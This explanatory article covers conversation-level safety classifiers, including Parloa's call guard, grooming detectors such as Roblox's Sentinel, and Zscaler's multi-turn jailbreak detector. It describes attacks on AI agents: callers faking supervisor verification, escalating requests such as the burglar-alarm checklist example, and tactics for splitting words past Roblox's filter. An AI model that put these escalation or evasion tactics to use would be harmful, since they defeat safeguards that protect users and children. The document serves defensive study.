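# Conversation-level safety classifiers used alongside per-message scoring

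## What a conversation-level classifier adds to per-message scoring

Chat systems use safety classifiers, programs that sort text into harmful and harmless, to decide what to block, what to send to a human reviewer and when to steer a user towards help. Most of these classifiers work on a single message, or on a message and its reply. A conversation-level classifier assesses the whole conversation so far. Operators tend to run it alongside a per-message classifier because a slur or threat is clear from one message, while a user's worsening distress, grooming or a slow build-up to a forbidden request may show only across many.

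*Inside Conversation Defense* (Luque Pérez, 2026) describes a case at Parloa, a company that builds AI agents for customer-service calls. A caller tells an AI agent that a supervisor has already verified their identity, then asks for the full Social Security number on file. The wording is not abusive or threatening, but the record of the call shows no verification. Parloa's testers had got past the protections of a collections and payments agent by impersonating supervisors and faking earlier steps of the call.

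Parloa already ran two filters on every message. Azure Content Safety, a Microsoft service, looks for hate, sexual content, violence, self-harm and jailbreak attempts (attempts to make a model give help that its rules forbid). Custom Filters compares the meaning of a message with lists of allowed and denied phrases. Neither filter receives the earlier part of the call, so neither can check the caller's claim. A third layer, Conversation Defense, is a language model that receives the whole call again at every turn. The transcript marks the origin of each entry, with the agent's replies and short notes of system events counted as trusted and anything the caller said counted as untrusted. If a caller claims to have been verified and no trusted entry supports it, the model can find the contradiction in the transcript without guessing at the caller's honesty from tone. The gain from reading the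 history depends partly on its format. Compared with a plain JSON transcript, the marked-up version raised detection of role switching, the category that includes false claims about what the system has done, by 11.6 percentage points.

### Definitions and notation

Write a conversation as x_1, x_2, ..., x_T, where each x_t is a turn, meaning one message by the user or the assistant. A per-message scorer computes

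s_t = f(x_t)

and flags the message when s_t reaches a threshold, τ. A conversation-level classifier computes

p_t = g(x_1, ..., x_t)

and flags the conversation when p_t reaches a threshold of its own, θ. The turns inside the brackets make up the prefix, the conversation up to turn t. Hu, Salih and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*, set up a detector at the security company Zscaler in nearly this form. They also define what amounts to an alarm time, the first turn at which the score reaches the threshold:

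t_alarm = min{ t : p_t ≥ θ }

If the score never gets there, the alarm time is infinite.

Suppose the classifier scores a conversation after each user message, and the scores at turns 1, 3, 5 and 7 are 0.05, 0.20, 0.62 and 0.90. A threshold θ of 0.6 flags the conversation at turn 5, before the assistant replies, while a threshold of 0.8 flags it at turn 7, after the assistant has replied at turn 6. Both thresholds catch the conversation, but if the reply at turn 6 was harmful, only the lower one could have prevented it.

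In principle, per-message scoring is a special case of conversation-level classification, since a conversation-level classifier could ignore everything except the newest message. It therefore has at least as much information as a message scorer. However, it requires more computation, because its input grows with each turn, and its training data must consist of labelled conversations, while a message scorer needs only labelled messages.

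*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) defines exactly which conversations a message scorer misses. A conversation fits the definition if it breaks a policy as a whole, its highest turn score stays below the scorer's threshold (max s_t < τ), and some function of the accumulated history reaches its own threshold. In the paper, each turn is a user's message together with its reply, but the definition also applies to single messages. The third condition excludes conversations whose text could not have revealed the harm. A better scorer or a lower τ would miss fewer conversations, so any claim about the share of attacks that message scoring misses applies only to one scorer at one threshold.

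### Live use and use after the fact

A live classifier can use only the conversation so far, and its verdict has to arrive in time to act on. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), the system can respond to a live flag by adding instructions to the model's prompt to steer its answer or, in a narrow set of cases, by stopping the model from answering. Parloa runs its guard in parallel with the agent's own model. In a small benchmark of 20 requests, the guard's median response time was 284 milliseconds, while the agent's model typically needs one to three seconds, so the caller seldom waits for the guard. If no clear verdict arrives after three attempts of three seconds each, the system blocks the reply.

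A classifier that runs after the fact does not have to decide quickly, so it can process the complete conversation, or a user's conversations over weeks. Its results usually lead to human review or action against an account. Assessment and action can also happen at different times. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Anthropic's model Claude assesses the conversation directly after each of its replies. These assessments feed offline review and do not by themselves block anything, according to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*.

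Live use also makes training harder, since a label on a finished conversation leaves open from which prefix onward the classifier ought to flag.

### What the classifier judges

A conversation is one of the units that a classifier can judge. The smallest unit is a single message. The next one up is an exchange, which is a reply together with the input that led to it. The exchange classifier in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) judges this unit.

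A window is a stretch of conversation of fixed size. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026) divided chat logs from the children's gaming platform into 38,856 windows of 50 lines each, because the same message can be innocent or part of grooming depending on what surrounds it. Fifty lines kept the input short enough for human reviewers and for language models, which tend to underuse the middle of a long text. However, a boundary between windows may split a pattern that the classifier should find. A rolling window, which moves forward with each new message, reduces this risk. ROOST, a group that promotes open-source safety tools, describes Roblox's grooming detector, Sentinel, as working this way, accumulating weak signals over a user's recent messages until there is a pattern for a safety team to investigate.

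Sentinel in effect assesses users rather than single messages. Roblox (2025) gives the example of someone asking "Where are you from?", which resembles the opening of known grooming conversations. One such message does not trigger human review, but a continued pattern does. Anthropic had a different reason for assessing users when it gave Claude the ability to operate a computer. A request to click a button on a website could be ordinary software testing or part of a fraud against advertisers, and the single interaction looks the same either way. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues) proposes summarising each interaction and then summarising each user's summaries, so that a reviewer can see the repetition. The paper also points out that a classifier which reduces every interaction to one number discards the information a reviewer would need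 to notice a click farm.

A classifier can read a whole conversation and still judge only part of it. Llama Guard 4, Meta's moderation model, accepts a full conversation but gives a verdict only on the last speaker. *LLaVAShield* (2025) therefore had to query it twice for each test conversation, once without the final assistant turn to get a verdict on the user and once with it to get a verdict on the assistant. Parloa's guard is somewhat similar, in that it reads the full call but the transcript marks the newest message as the one under review. Such a model can catch the caller with the invented supervisor, because the history is relevant to the latest message. It is less obviously suited to a conversation in which no single message is harmful, even in context.

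### Patterns that span turns

Researchers name multi-turn patterns in different ways and the names overlap, but each pattern rests on some relation between turns.

In an escalating conversation, each request goes a little further than the one before, so a classifier has to consider the order of the requests. Order matters much less when someone splits a forbidden task into parts, because each question is innocent by itself and only the combined answers are harmful. To recognise persistence after refusal, a classifier needs the assistant's turns as well as the user's, because a reworded request is suspicious only if the assistant has already declined it. Hu and colleagues train their detector on all three patterns. Mishra and colleagues include a privacy version of task splitting, in which harmless facts about a person are together enough to identify or locate them.

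Trust-building happens more slowly. Roblox describes how friendly chats, supportive messages and shared interests take on another meaning over a long history, especially between users of different ages. Even the full text of the conversation may not be enough to recognize this pattern, because the age gap is account information and may not appear in the messages.

Worsening distress involves no deception, and often no wish to get round a rule. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes requests that look ordinary or ambiguous on their own but mean something very different after earlier signs of distress. Those signs may even appear in another conversation, a possibility that OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* also raises.

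All of these patterns also appear in harmless conversations. A student working through a chemistry course asks progressively harder questions, someone who got a useless answer asks again, and most people who are friendly over many weeks have no ulterior motive. Hu and colleagues deliberately included harmless conversations with rising complexity, polite follow-ups or great length in their training data. Such examples are called hard negatives, and without them a classifier can easily learn to treat long conversations as dangerous.

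### Recall, precision and false-positive rate

Recall is the share of harmful conversations that the classifier flags. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are harmful. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that the classifier flags, and it matters a great deal whether those items are messages or conversations.

*Peak + Accumulation* (Corll, 2026) tested a rule that converts suspicious phrases in single messages into a score for the conversation. The rule flagged 534 of 588 attack conversations (90.8% recall) and 121 of 10,066 harmless ones (a 1.2% false-positive rate). Of the 655 flags, 534 were correct, a precision of 81.5%.

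Recall is measured only on harmful conversations, and the false-positive rate only on harmless ones. Precision depends on both groups, so it varies with how common harm is in the test set. Parloa measured 97.4% precision and 91.2% recall for its guard on 1,803 labelled conversations. The guard left 95.3% of legitimate callers unflagged, which is a false-positive rate of 4.7%. If all these figures come from the same set of conversations, about two thirds of that set were attacks. If only one call in a hundred on a real phone line were an attack, the same recall and false-positive rate would give a precision of about 16%, and roughly five flags in six would fall on legitimate callers.

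### Why the highest message score is a poor substitute

Even with a decent message scorer, using the highest s_t in a conversation as the conversation's score is a poor substitute for the second classifier. It flags a conversation whenever any message in it is flagged, which works badly on both harmful and harmless conversations, for different reasons.

Per-message scores can lack the information needed to identify a harmful conversation. Two calls to Parloa's agent could be identical except that one log contains a real verification and the other contains some other routine event. The caller's words are the same, and neither log entry warrants a high score on its own, so both calls can produce the same list of message scores. In that case, no rule that uses only the list, such as taking the maximum or the average, can distinguish the calls.

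This limit appeared in Corll's tests. The rule flagged nothing in two further datasets, one of attacks that escalate in innocuous language and one of social engineering. Corll's scorer matched fixed phrases, so a trained scorer would probably do better. But it could do so only to the extent that single messages in those attacks look suspicious, and the attackers chose their wording to avoid that.

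For some harms, message scores do almost as well as conversation scores. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) used a language model to rate chatbots on each exchange in isolation and, separately, on the whole conversation. The average exchange score closely tracked the whole-conversation score. Perhaps a chatbot that handles a vulnerable person badly does so repeatedly, so that individual exchanges contain most of the information. Still, the two scores could agree on average but differ badly in particular conversations, and the paper acknowledges that isolated ratings cannot capture how earlier context changes the meaning of a later exchange.

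With harmless conversations the trouble is arithmetic. Let p, without a subscript, be the scorer's false-positive rate per message. A harmless conversation of N messages escapes a flag only if every one of its messages does. If errors are independent, the chance of that is (1-p)^N, so the chance of at least one false flag is

1-(1-p)^N

| False-positive rate per message | 10 messages | 50 messages | 200 messages |
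|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2.0% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 18.1% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 86.6% |

A scorer that wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages would flag about two in five harmless conversations of 50 messages. To flag only 1% of those conversations, the operator would need a per-message rate of about 0.02%, or one false flag in 5,000 messages. That requires a high threshold, but catching harmful conversations in which every message looks mild requires a low one, and the operator can set only one. The same effect appears when matches are counted per user. Roblox notes that very active users can look riskier merely because they produce more matches, and it corrects for volume.

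Real scoring errors are correlated, which usually lowers the false-positive rate per conversation. Someone writing a crime novel will set off the same scorer repeatedly, while most users never set it off. Suppose a scorer has a 1% false-positive rate per message, but all its errors fall in 2% of harmless conversations, where it flags half the messages. Over 50 messages, about 2% of harmless conversations get a flag, compared with 39.5% if the errors were independent. In the extreme case, where either all of a conversation's messages trip the scorer or none do, the rate per conversation is p. If a false flag on one message made others in the same conversation less likely, the rate would be higher than under independence, up to N times p, but it is hard to see why that would happen in chat. When errors cluster, fewer people get false flags, but the novelist gets them in every session.

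Because the degree of correlation is hard to guess, it makes more sense to measure the false-alarm rate per conversation directly. *Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) does this for image generators, where a monitor checks for copied training images at each step of generation. Scores at neighbouring steps are strongly correlated, so dividing the permitted false alarms among the steps can be needlessly strict. The paper instead takes the highest score from each of many harmless runs and sets the threshold from those maxima. This also needs less data. At a 5% false-alarm rate over 18 steps, the minimum is 19 harmless runs instead of 359. An operator of a chat system could do the same with harmless conversations, provided that their lengths match the real traffic, since a threshold set on short chats would produce too many false alarms on long ones. This method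 corrects the false-alarm rate but does not help detect the caller with the invented supervisor, whose messages score low wherever the threshold is set.

False positives also compound for a conversation-level classifier, because in live use it produces a new p_t at every turn and each one could cross θ. Successive prefixes share most of their text, so the classifier's errors on them should be strongly correlated, but how much this limits the compounding depends on the classifier. An encouraging result comes from banking, where *TRACK* (2026) tested models that look for money laundering in an account's transactions. Models that learned which transactions to weigh kept a low false-positive rate as ordinary activity was added to harmless accounts, without the steady rise that simple compounding predicts.

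*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports less reassuring results from a set-up closer to a live chat monitor. Language models checked step-by-step traces of another model's work before they could see the conclusion, and a flag at any step counted as a flag on the whole trace. As the monitor, DeepSeek V4 Flash flagged 82% of the traces that deserved no flag, while Claude Fable 5 flagged about 3%. The false-positive rate for a live conversation-level classifier should therefore count every harmless conversation that the classifier flags at any turn, because a rate measured only on finished conversations can be far too low.

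## Grooming detection on chat platforms

In grooming, an adult builds an emotional bond with a child in order to sexually abuse them. Researchers first studied conversation-level detection closely as a way to find grooming in chats between human users. *Early Detection of Sexual Predators in Chats* (Vogt, Leser and Akbik, 2021) describes how such a chat usually develops. It opens with personal questions and trust-building, which look much like the start of any new acquaintance. Later the adult gets the child used to sexual topics, isolates the child from other people and tries to arrange a meeting. Even this later stage can resemble a consensual conversation between two adults or two teenagers, but the signs that distinguish it include talk about the age difference and questions about the child's relationship with their parents.

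Real grooming chats are very hard to obtain, for legal and privacy reasons. Vogt and colleagues knew of only one study that had used them, and its data, from the children's game MovieStarPlanet, is not available to other researchers. Nearly everyone else relied on chats published by the Perverted Justice Foundation, whose trained volunteers posed as children in public chat rooms and helped the authorities convict the adults who approached them. The foundation ended its decoy operations in 2019.

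### The PAN 2012 competition

PAN, a series of competitions in digital text forensics, used these chats in a 2012 task on sexual predators. The organisers added harmless chats from public chat channels and from Omegle, a site that paired strangers at random. Some of the added chats were sexual conversations between consenting adults, which made them good hard negatives. The organisers split every chat at pauses longer than 25 minutes and dropped segments of more than 150 messages. This left about 222,000 segments, 2.58% of them from grooming chats.

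The training set contained 66,914 conversations and 97,671 users, according to *Conversation Level Constraints on Pedophile*, a paper by one of the competing teams. Only 142 of the users were predators. A system that flagged nobody would have been right about 99.85% of users, so accuracy is a nearly useless measure here.

PAN's *Sexual Predator Identification 2012* required competitors to find the predators among all the users and to find the lines in the predators' conversations that were most distinctive of their bad behaviour. The organisers gave no guidelines for the second task on which posts counted as grooming, so *Conversation Level Constraints on Pedophile* used a published account of the stages of grooming and compiled a dictionary of words and expressions for each stage. *Large-scale analysis of grooming in modern social networks* (2020) reviews systems that recognise such stages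 and credits the best F-score, a measure that combines precision and recall, to a dictionary-based filter.

A team led by Esaú Villatoro-Tello won the task of finding the predators, using a two-stage method. Before the first stage, the team removed segments that had only one participant, had fewer than six contributions per user, or were full of special characters, which often formed pictures. About a tenth of the corpus remained. As Vogt and colleagues point out, many short segments from grooming chats contain no predatory language, so a classifier trained on them would have learned to treat small talk as grooming.

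In the first stage, a classifier sorted the remaining segments into suspicious and harmless ones. In the second, another classifier identified the predator and the victim in the suspicious segments. Separating these tasks makes sense because the victim is part of the same conversation and may use many of the same words. Later researchers refined the method with behavioural features, such as how many questions each person asks.

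The winners assumed that predators usually follow the same pattern when they approach a child. *Large-scale analysis of grooming in modern social networks* disputes this, citing research that found three types of predator, each with its own approach. A more basic problem for live use was that the corpus consisted of short segments in no particular order, so nobody could tell how far into a chat a system would have caught the predator. That matters a great deal to anyone trying to stop the abuse, though not much to investigators preparing a prosecution.

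### Warning while the chat is still going on

Vogt and colleagues studied how early a system could warn of grooming. Their system classifies the conversation so far after each new message, then either raises a warning or waits. It never declares a chat harmless while more messages may follow, because a predator could then evade it by starting with a long innocent exchange.

To measure earliness, the researchers needed complete chats. They found 497 complete grooming chats, averaging 2,075 messages, in ChatCoder2, another collection from Perverted Justice. They found no complete harmless chats, so they used PAN's harmless segments, which averaged 36 messages. This mismatch affects how reliable the results are.

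The detector has two tiers. In the first, a version of BERT, a language model that the team fine-tuned for the purpose, takes in the latest 50 messages together and decides whether they look like grooming. The window moves forward with each new message. The second tier is a simple vote. Write d_t = 1 if the window ending at message t looks like grooming and d_t = 0 if it does not. The system counts the positive decisions among the last ten,

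V_t = d_(t-9) + ... + d_t

and warns as soon as V_t reaches a number s that the team calls skepticism. They tried every value from 1 to 10 and used 5 for their main results.

Here is a made-up chat, with the classifier's decision after each of the first 14 messages:

| Message | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
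| Decision d_t | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Count V_t | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 |

With s = 5, the warning comes at message 12. The isolated positive decision at message 3 does not trigger a warning by itself, but it counts toward the one at message 12. At message 13, that decision drops out of the last ten and a new positive decision enters, so the count stays at 5. With s = 4 the system would have warned at message 10, and with s = 6 at message 14.

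The vote protects against a classifier whose decisions fluctuate, but much less against a single misleading message, because each message stays in the window for 50 successive decisions. If one message is enough to cause a wrong decision, five wrong decisions can follow within five messages.

#### Penalising late warnings

An ordinary F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, takes no account of when a warning arrives. Vogt and colleagues therefore used a latency-weighted F1 that other researchers had developed for detecting depression on social media. If the warning comes after l messages (the alarm time, counted in messages), the penalty is

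penalty(l) = -1 + 2 / (1 + exp(-p(l - 1)))

A warning after the first message has a penalty of 0, and the penalty approaches 1 as the delay grows, at a rate set by the constant p. The convention is to choose p so that the penalty reaches 0.5 at the median chat length, but here that would have been message 1,055, which the team thought far too late. They instead used chats in which annotators had labelled individual grooming messages. In the median chat, about 20 of these had appeared by message 90, so they chose p ≈ 0.0123, which puts the penalty at 0.5 there. The warning at message 12 in the example would have a penalty of about 0.07, and a warning at message 200 about 0.84.

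The choice of p is somewhat arbitrary. The point at which a chat becomes suspicious varied so much between chats that the team would have preferred a separate value of p for each one.

The speed of a detector is 1 minus the median penalty over the grooming chats it caught, and the final score is F1 multiplied by speed. Because speed uses the median, a detector that warned after 18 messages in just over half of those chats and after 1,000 in the rest would get the same speed as one that always warned after 18.

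| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Median messages before warning | Speed | Latency-weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 54 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| BERT-base | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 18 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| MobileBERT | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 44 | 0.72 | 0.58 |

BERT-large, the biggest of the three, did worse than BERT-base mainly because one of its three training runs went badly. As expected, raising s increased precision, lowered recall and delayed warnings. For BERT-base and MobileBERT, the combined score hardly changed between s = 3 and s = 7, so an operator could choose a value in that range based on which kind of error is worse.

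#### How much the early warnings prove

The model flagged grooming chats after a median of 18 messages, which is surprisingly early for chats that run to about 2,000, especially as the opening is supposed to be hard to classify. The model may have detected real early signs of grooming, such as questions about age. But every grooming chat in the data came from a decoy operation and every harmless one came from somewhere else, so the model may also have learned to recognise the source, and the test cannot show which explanation is right.

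Decoys also differ from children. Linguists found that the Perverted Justice chats lack the forceful persuasion and extortion that occur in real grooming. The chats are old, too, and contain no emojis.

The figures for false warnings are also weak because they come from segments. The team measured speed on complete chats, but had no complete harmless chats on which to measure precision and recall. The published precision, recall and class sizes imply that BERT-base wrongly flagged roughly 2.6% of harmless segments. These errors would add up over the many segments of a long friendship. Grooming segments also made up about one in nine of the test set. If they made up one in a thousand, fewer than 4% of flagged segments would be grooming.

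Vogt and colleagues expected their models to have particular trouble with chats between couples. The harmless chats in their data included sexual conversations between strangers but hardly any conversations between people in a relationship, and BERT-large flagged passages that could have come from an ordinary couple. They did not consider their models ready for real use.

A grooming detector could run on a platform's own server, where trained staff could check each warning before anyone acted on it. With end-to-end encryption, it would have to run on a phone, where even the small MobileBERT model needed about 1.9 seconds per decision. Warnings might then go to parents, who aren't trained to judge them. A predator could also install the software and use it to practice writing messages that don't trigger a warning.

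Later work has addressed two of the gaps. *Revisiting Early Detection of Sexual Predators via Turn-level Optimization* (2025) uses labels for the grooming strategy in individual turns instead of labels for whole chats. *Enhancing Privacy in the Early Detection of Sexual Predators* (2025) explores federated learning, which trains a model without collecting all the data in one place, to protect the privacy of the people whose chats are used for training.

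### Roblox's Sentinel

Companies such as YouTube and Microsoft were already using automated grooming detection in 2021, with far more data than academics had, but Vogt and colleagues knew of no details about how those systems worked or how well they performed. Roblox has been more open about its system, Sentinel, which it has run since late 2024 and whose code it released in August 2025.

Sentinel works beside a text filter that checks each message before other players see it. The filter replaces forbidden words or whole messages with hash signs, and it also tries to stop users from sharing phone numbers and other personal information. Roblox has released a separate per-message classifier that detects when users ask for or share personal information. ROOST gives the example of "What school do you go to", which contains no personal data but which a safety team would want to know about.

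Unlike the filter, which has to produce a result immediately, Sentinel can wait for more evidence. It still has to keep up with about 6.1 billion chat messages a day, which it processes as one-minute snapshots.

#### Comparing messages with examples

Sentinel relies on two collections of examples. For the harmful collection, human moderators label snippets from conversations in which they have found clear evidence of child endangerment. Roblox had about 13,000 of these examples in use when it released the code. The harmless collection comes from users with a long record of good behaviour. Roblox took these examples from its own chat so that the system would learn the platform's slang and not mistake it for something sinister. (Its announcement calls the harmless collection "positive", while the code uses that word for the harmful one.)

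The system converts each new message into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares it with the embeddings of harmful and harmless examples. The message's score depends on the ratio of its similarity to each group. If the comparison is inconclusive, the score is zero. This design suits rare harms because it can work with few harmful examples and moderators can add new patterns as they discover them.

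#### From message scores to a user's score

The next step combines the scores of a user's recent messages. An average would work badly, because a predator who mixes a few probing questions into a lot of friendly chat would have a low one. According to the documentation of Roblox's *Sentinel*, the default is skewness, a measure of how lopsided a set of numbers is. In its textbook form, with m the mean of n scores and σ their standard deviation, it is

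skewness = (1/n) Σ ((s_i - m) / σ)³

Cubing gives great weight to the few scores far above the mean. In a hypothetical example, three users have each sent 100 messages. Messages that resemble grooming score 0.5 and all others score 0.

| Messages that resemble grooming | Average score | Skewness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 100 | 0.005 | 9.8 |
| 5 of 100 | 0.025 | 4.1 |
| 50 of 100 | 0.25 | 0 |

Sentinel uses skewness to correct for the number of messages a user sends. A user with five suspicious messages out of 100 has an average score close to zero but a high skewness, and a user with 500 out of 10,000 would have the same skewness.

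The table also shows that skewness is highest for the user with a single suspicious message and zero for the user whose messages are suspicious half the time. Under the textbook formula, skewness alone therefore cannot explain why Roblox waits for a continued pattern before a human review. The company also mentions flags for users whose overall pattern strongly resembles harmful communication, which may catch persistent offenders. Other operators can choose a different formula from the library, such as the maximum score or the average of the three highest, and compare the options on their own labelled data.

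Sentinel is a conversation-level system only in a limited sense. According to its documentation, it scores each message separately and then combines the scores, so reordering a user's messages would not change the skewness. It can detect an unusual number of probing questions but not whether they became more intimate over time. It also combines only one user's messages, so a child's replies do not affect the adult's score. Vogt's window classifier receives 50 messages from both people in order and could in principle use both the order and the replies, but a language model must process the whole window again after every message. With billions of messages a day, Roblox had good reason to prefer a method that needs less computation. Researchers have since built running risk scores for chats with AI models on a similar principle.

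#### What happens to a flag

A Sentinel flag opens an investigation. The documentation describes the system as a candidate generator that favours recall over precision, so false positives are expected. Trained analysts, many of them former CIA or FBI agents, review the flagged cases, and the company reports some to the police or to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports. The analysts' decisions also go back into the example collections. This feedback keeps the system current but biases it towards patterns similar to those it already finds, because a groomer whom nobody flags or reports never becomes an example.

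Roblox says that Sentinel helped it submit about 1,200 reports of potential child exploitation to the National Center in the first half of 2025. It also says that this proactive approach accounted for 35% of the cases it detected, and that many of these came to light before anyone could have filed an abuse report. Roblox published these figures while it was facing lawsuits and criticism over child safety, as The Star's *Roblox rolls out open-source AI system to protect kids from predators* (2025) notes. The figures suggest that Sentinel finds cases worth reporting, but they aren't enough to calculate its recall or precision. Recall depends on how many cases Sentinel missed, which nobody knows, and precision depends on how many flags analysts dismissed, which the figures don't include.

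### What Roblox's filter let through

Researchers at two universities in Arizona tested Roblox's chat moderation in *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*. They recorded video of the public chat in four popular games in 2024 and 2025 and used software to convert it into text, which gave them about two million messages from 105,214 users. The software recovered 92% of the lines in two hours of chat that had also been transcribed manually.

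The recordings show chat as players see it, after filtering, so any harmful message still legible in them got at least partly past the filter. They do not show what Sentinel flagged, because its flags go to analysts and do not change the text on the screen. Because some offenders persisted, the researchers conclude that Roblox largely moderates message by message, without taking a user's behaviour into account. That fairly describes what appears in the chat, but Roblox may have been investigating some of the same users out of sight.

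The study treats each of its 38,856 windows of 50 lines as a conversation. The game's chat box shows messages from everyone on a server, which can hold between 15 and 48 players depending on the game, so one window may contain several conversations at once or only part of one.

#### The missed messages

The grooming that remained visible rarely depended on a forbidden word. In one exchange, a user said they wanted to see the other player, asked about an address, and then proposed meeting that day. In another, a user asked someone's age, was told nine, and then made a sexual suggestion. Others offered expensive in-game items for pictures, or asked which other apps the child used in order to continue the chat elsewhere. A per-message scorer might well catch the last step of some of these exchanges, but the earlier steps are ordinary remarks among children playing a game.

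To study how users get around the filter, the team also reviewed 12,612 messages from 94 users who had each had at least seven messages masked. The most common technique was to spread a blocked phrase over several lines. After the filter masked one request for a phone number, the user sent "numbe" and then "r". Another user referred to the chat service Discord as an app that starts with "disco" and ends with "rd". Users also wrote digits as words, swapped letters for similar-looking symbols and tried different variants until one got through.

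The hash signs make this easier because the sender can see at once which attempt has failed, whereas a flag that only an analyst sees reveals nothing to the sender.

The researchers recommend that Roblox judge a window of conversation instead of single messages. They accept that this may cost too much to do for everyone, and suggest reserving it for users the filter has repeatedly caught.

#### How a language model labelled the conversations

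Two million messages were too many to review by hand, so the researchers filtered them with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They ran it on their own computers to avoid sending children's chats to an outside company. They prompted it with instructions and some worked examples to label each conversation absolutely safe, possibly safe, possibly unsafe or absolutely unsafe. They analysed only the 5,208 conversations labelled absolutely unsafe.

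The prompt listed mild swearing such as "damn" and any talk about sexuality as "absolutely unsafe", along with grooming and threats. The unsafe label therefore covers a lot of content that few parents would worry about.

To check the labels, two people annotated 2,000 randomly chosen conversations. After they removed those not in English, 1,680 were safe and 287 unsafe. The model found 71% of the unsafe ones, but only about 32% of the conversations it flagged were unsafe. It labelled 74% of all conversations correctly, whereas calling every conversation safe would have been correct 85% of the time. These results may somewhat overstate the model's performance, since the team chose the worked examples after studying models' errors on the annotated conversations.

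The check also used a looser definition of "unsafe" than the analysis did. In the check, the researchers counted every label except "absolutely safe" as unsafe, including "possibly safe". They then analysed only conversations with the strongest label, which is probably right more often but also misses more unsafe conversations.

In a second check, which suited the study better, the researchers reviewed 440 of the flagged conversations, sampling from each category of harm until they found no new patterns. They confirmed 322 (73%), including 54 of 80 for grooming and only 39 of 80 for sexual content.

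#### What such labels can support

A model with this error rate is still a useful search tool. It narrowed a corpus too large for anyone to read to a few thousand conversations, and people then confirmed which were harmful. The 54 confirmed cases show that grooming remained visible in public chat after filtering. The model's mistakes do not weaken that finding, because it rests on human review.

The researchers describe their results as a lower bound on the amount of unsafe chat because the model misses more than a quarter of it. This holds for the conversations that people confirmed as unsafe, but the model's raw counts can be far too high. In the annotated sample, it flagged about 640 conversations, although only 287 in the sample were unsafe. The human annotations alone give a better estimate. Annotators judged 14.6% of a random sample unsafe, with a sampling error of about 1.6 percentage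 points either way. That figure covers everything they considered unsafe in the public chat of four games, so it is not a rate of grooming.

The ranking of harms is doubtful for a similar reason. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* concludes that grooming dominates, and the team did confirm more conversations for grooming than for any other harm. But they had also reviewed more conversations for grooming than for bullying or profanity, and across the whole corpus the model had flagged more conversations for each of those two than for grooming.

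Using the model's labels as ground truth to evaluate a new classifier would be even riskier. A perfect conversation-level classifier would flag exactly the 287 unsafe conversations in the annotated sample, but measured against the model's labels, it would appear to have 32% recall and 71% precision.

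## A jailbreak detector trained on whole conversations

The jailbreak detector that Hu and colleagues built at Zscaler uses two networks. The first converts each turn into numbers separately. The second, which is smaller, compares the turns with one another and can also use their individual words. The detector then outputs a single probability that the conversation is a jailbreak. This approach is partly like that of Sentinel, which scores each message separately and then combines the scores, and partly like that of Vogt's grooming detector, which processes 50 messages together.

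### One conversation, step by step

Suppose a user asks an AI model how burglar alarms work, then why they sometimes fail, and then how a thief in a novel might exploit those failures. The model answers all three questions. The user then asks the model to rewrite its last answer as a checklist for a particular brand of alarm. The detector assesses the whole conversation, now seven turns long, before the model replies.

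The first network is Multilingual E5-base, an existing language model with 278 million parameters that converts text into embeddings. It splits each turn into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps only the first 256. It then produces an embedding for each token and a summary embedding for the turn. Because it processes the seven turns separately, the summary embedding of the last request reflects the demand for a checklist but not the thief.

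The seven summaries go into the second network, together with an extra position that belongs to no turn and gathers evidence about the whole conversation. This network is a transformer with four layers. In each layer, every position takes in information from the others according to a set of attention weights. In the standard formula, the weight that position i gives to position j is

a_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m / √d)

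Here q_i and k_j are lists of d numbers that the network computes from positions i and j. The sum runs over all positions, so the weights given by position i add up to 1. After training, the last request might give a large weight to the question about the thief, and its embedding would then reflect both the request and the question.

Attention among the turn summaries is called self-attention. A summary can lose details of a long turn, such as the brand of the alarm, so each layer also has cross-attention, which weights the embeddings of individual tokens.

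At the end, the network converts the evidence at the extra position into two logits (raw scores), z_jailbreak and z_safe, and turns them into a probability:

p = exp(z_jailbreak) / (exp(z_jailbreak) + exp(z_safe))

Logits of 1.2 and -0.4 would give a probability of 0.83. The main tests used a threshold of 0.5, so the detector would flag this conversation, and an operator could block the request before the model wrote the checklist.

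It is unclear whether Zscaler's customers have this protection. Zscaler's product paper (2026) describes AI Guard, a set of filters that run in parallel on each prompt and response. A customer's policy combines the filters' outputs and determines whether to allow, log, block or redact the text or to coach the user. The paper warns that a risk may emerge only after several turns, but it presents its core detectors as checks on prompts and responses, not on whole conversations.

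### How much computation the design saves

The detector uses at most 24 turns. If 24 turns of 256 tokens were joined into one text, each attention layer would compare every token with every other across 6,144 tokens, or about 37.7 million pairs. Processing the turns separately in the encoder reduces this to 24 × 256², or about 1.6 million pairs per layer. The second network adds few comparisons, since self-attention over the 24 summaries and the extra position compares 625 pairs per layer, and cross-attention from those positions to all the tokens compares at most about 154,000.

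The number of pairs falls by a factor of more than 20, but the total computation falls much less, because much of a transformer's work on each token doesn't depend on the length of the text. By a rough count for an encoder of this size, separate encoding about halves the computation for a full 24-turn conversation.

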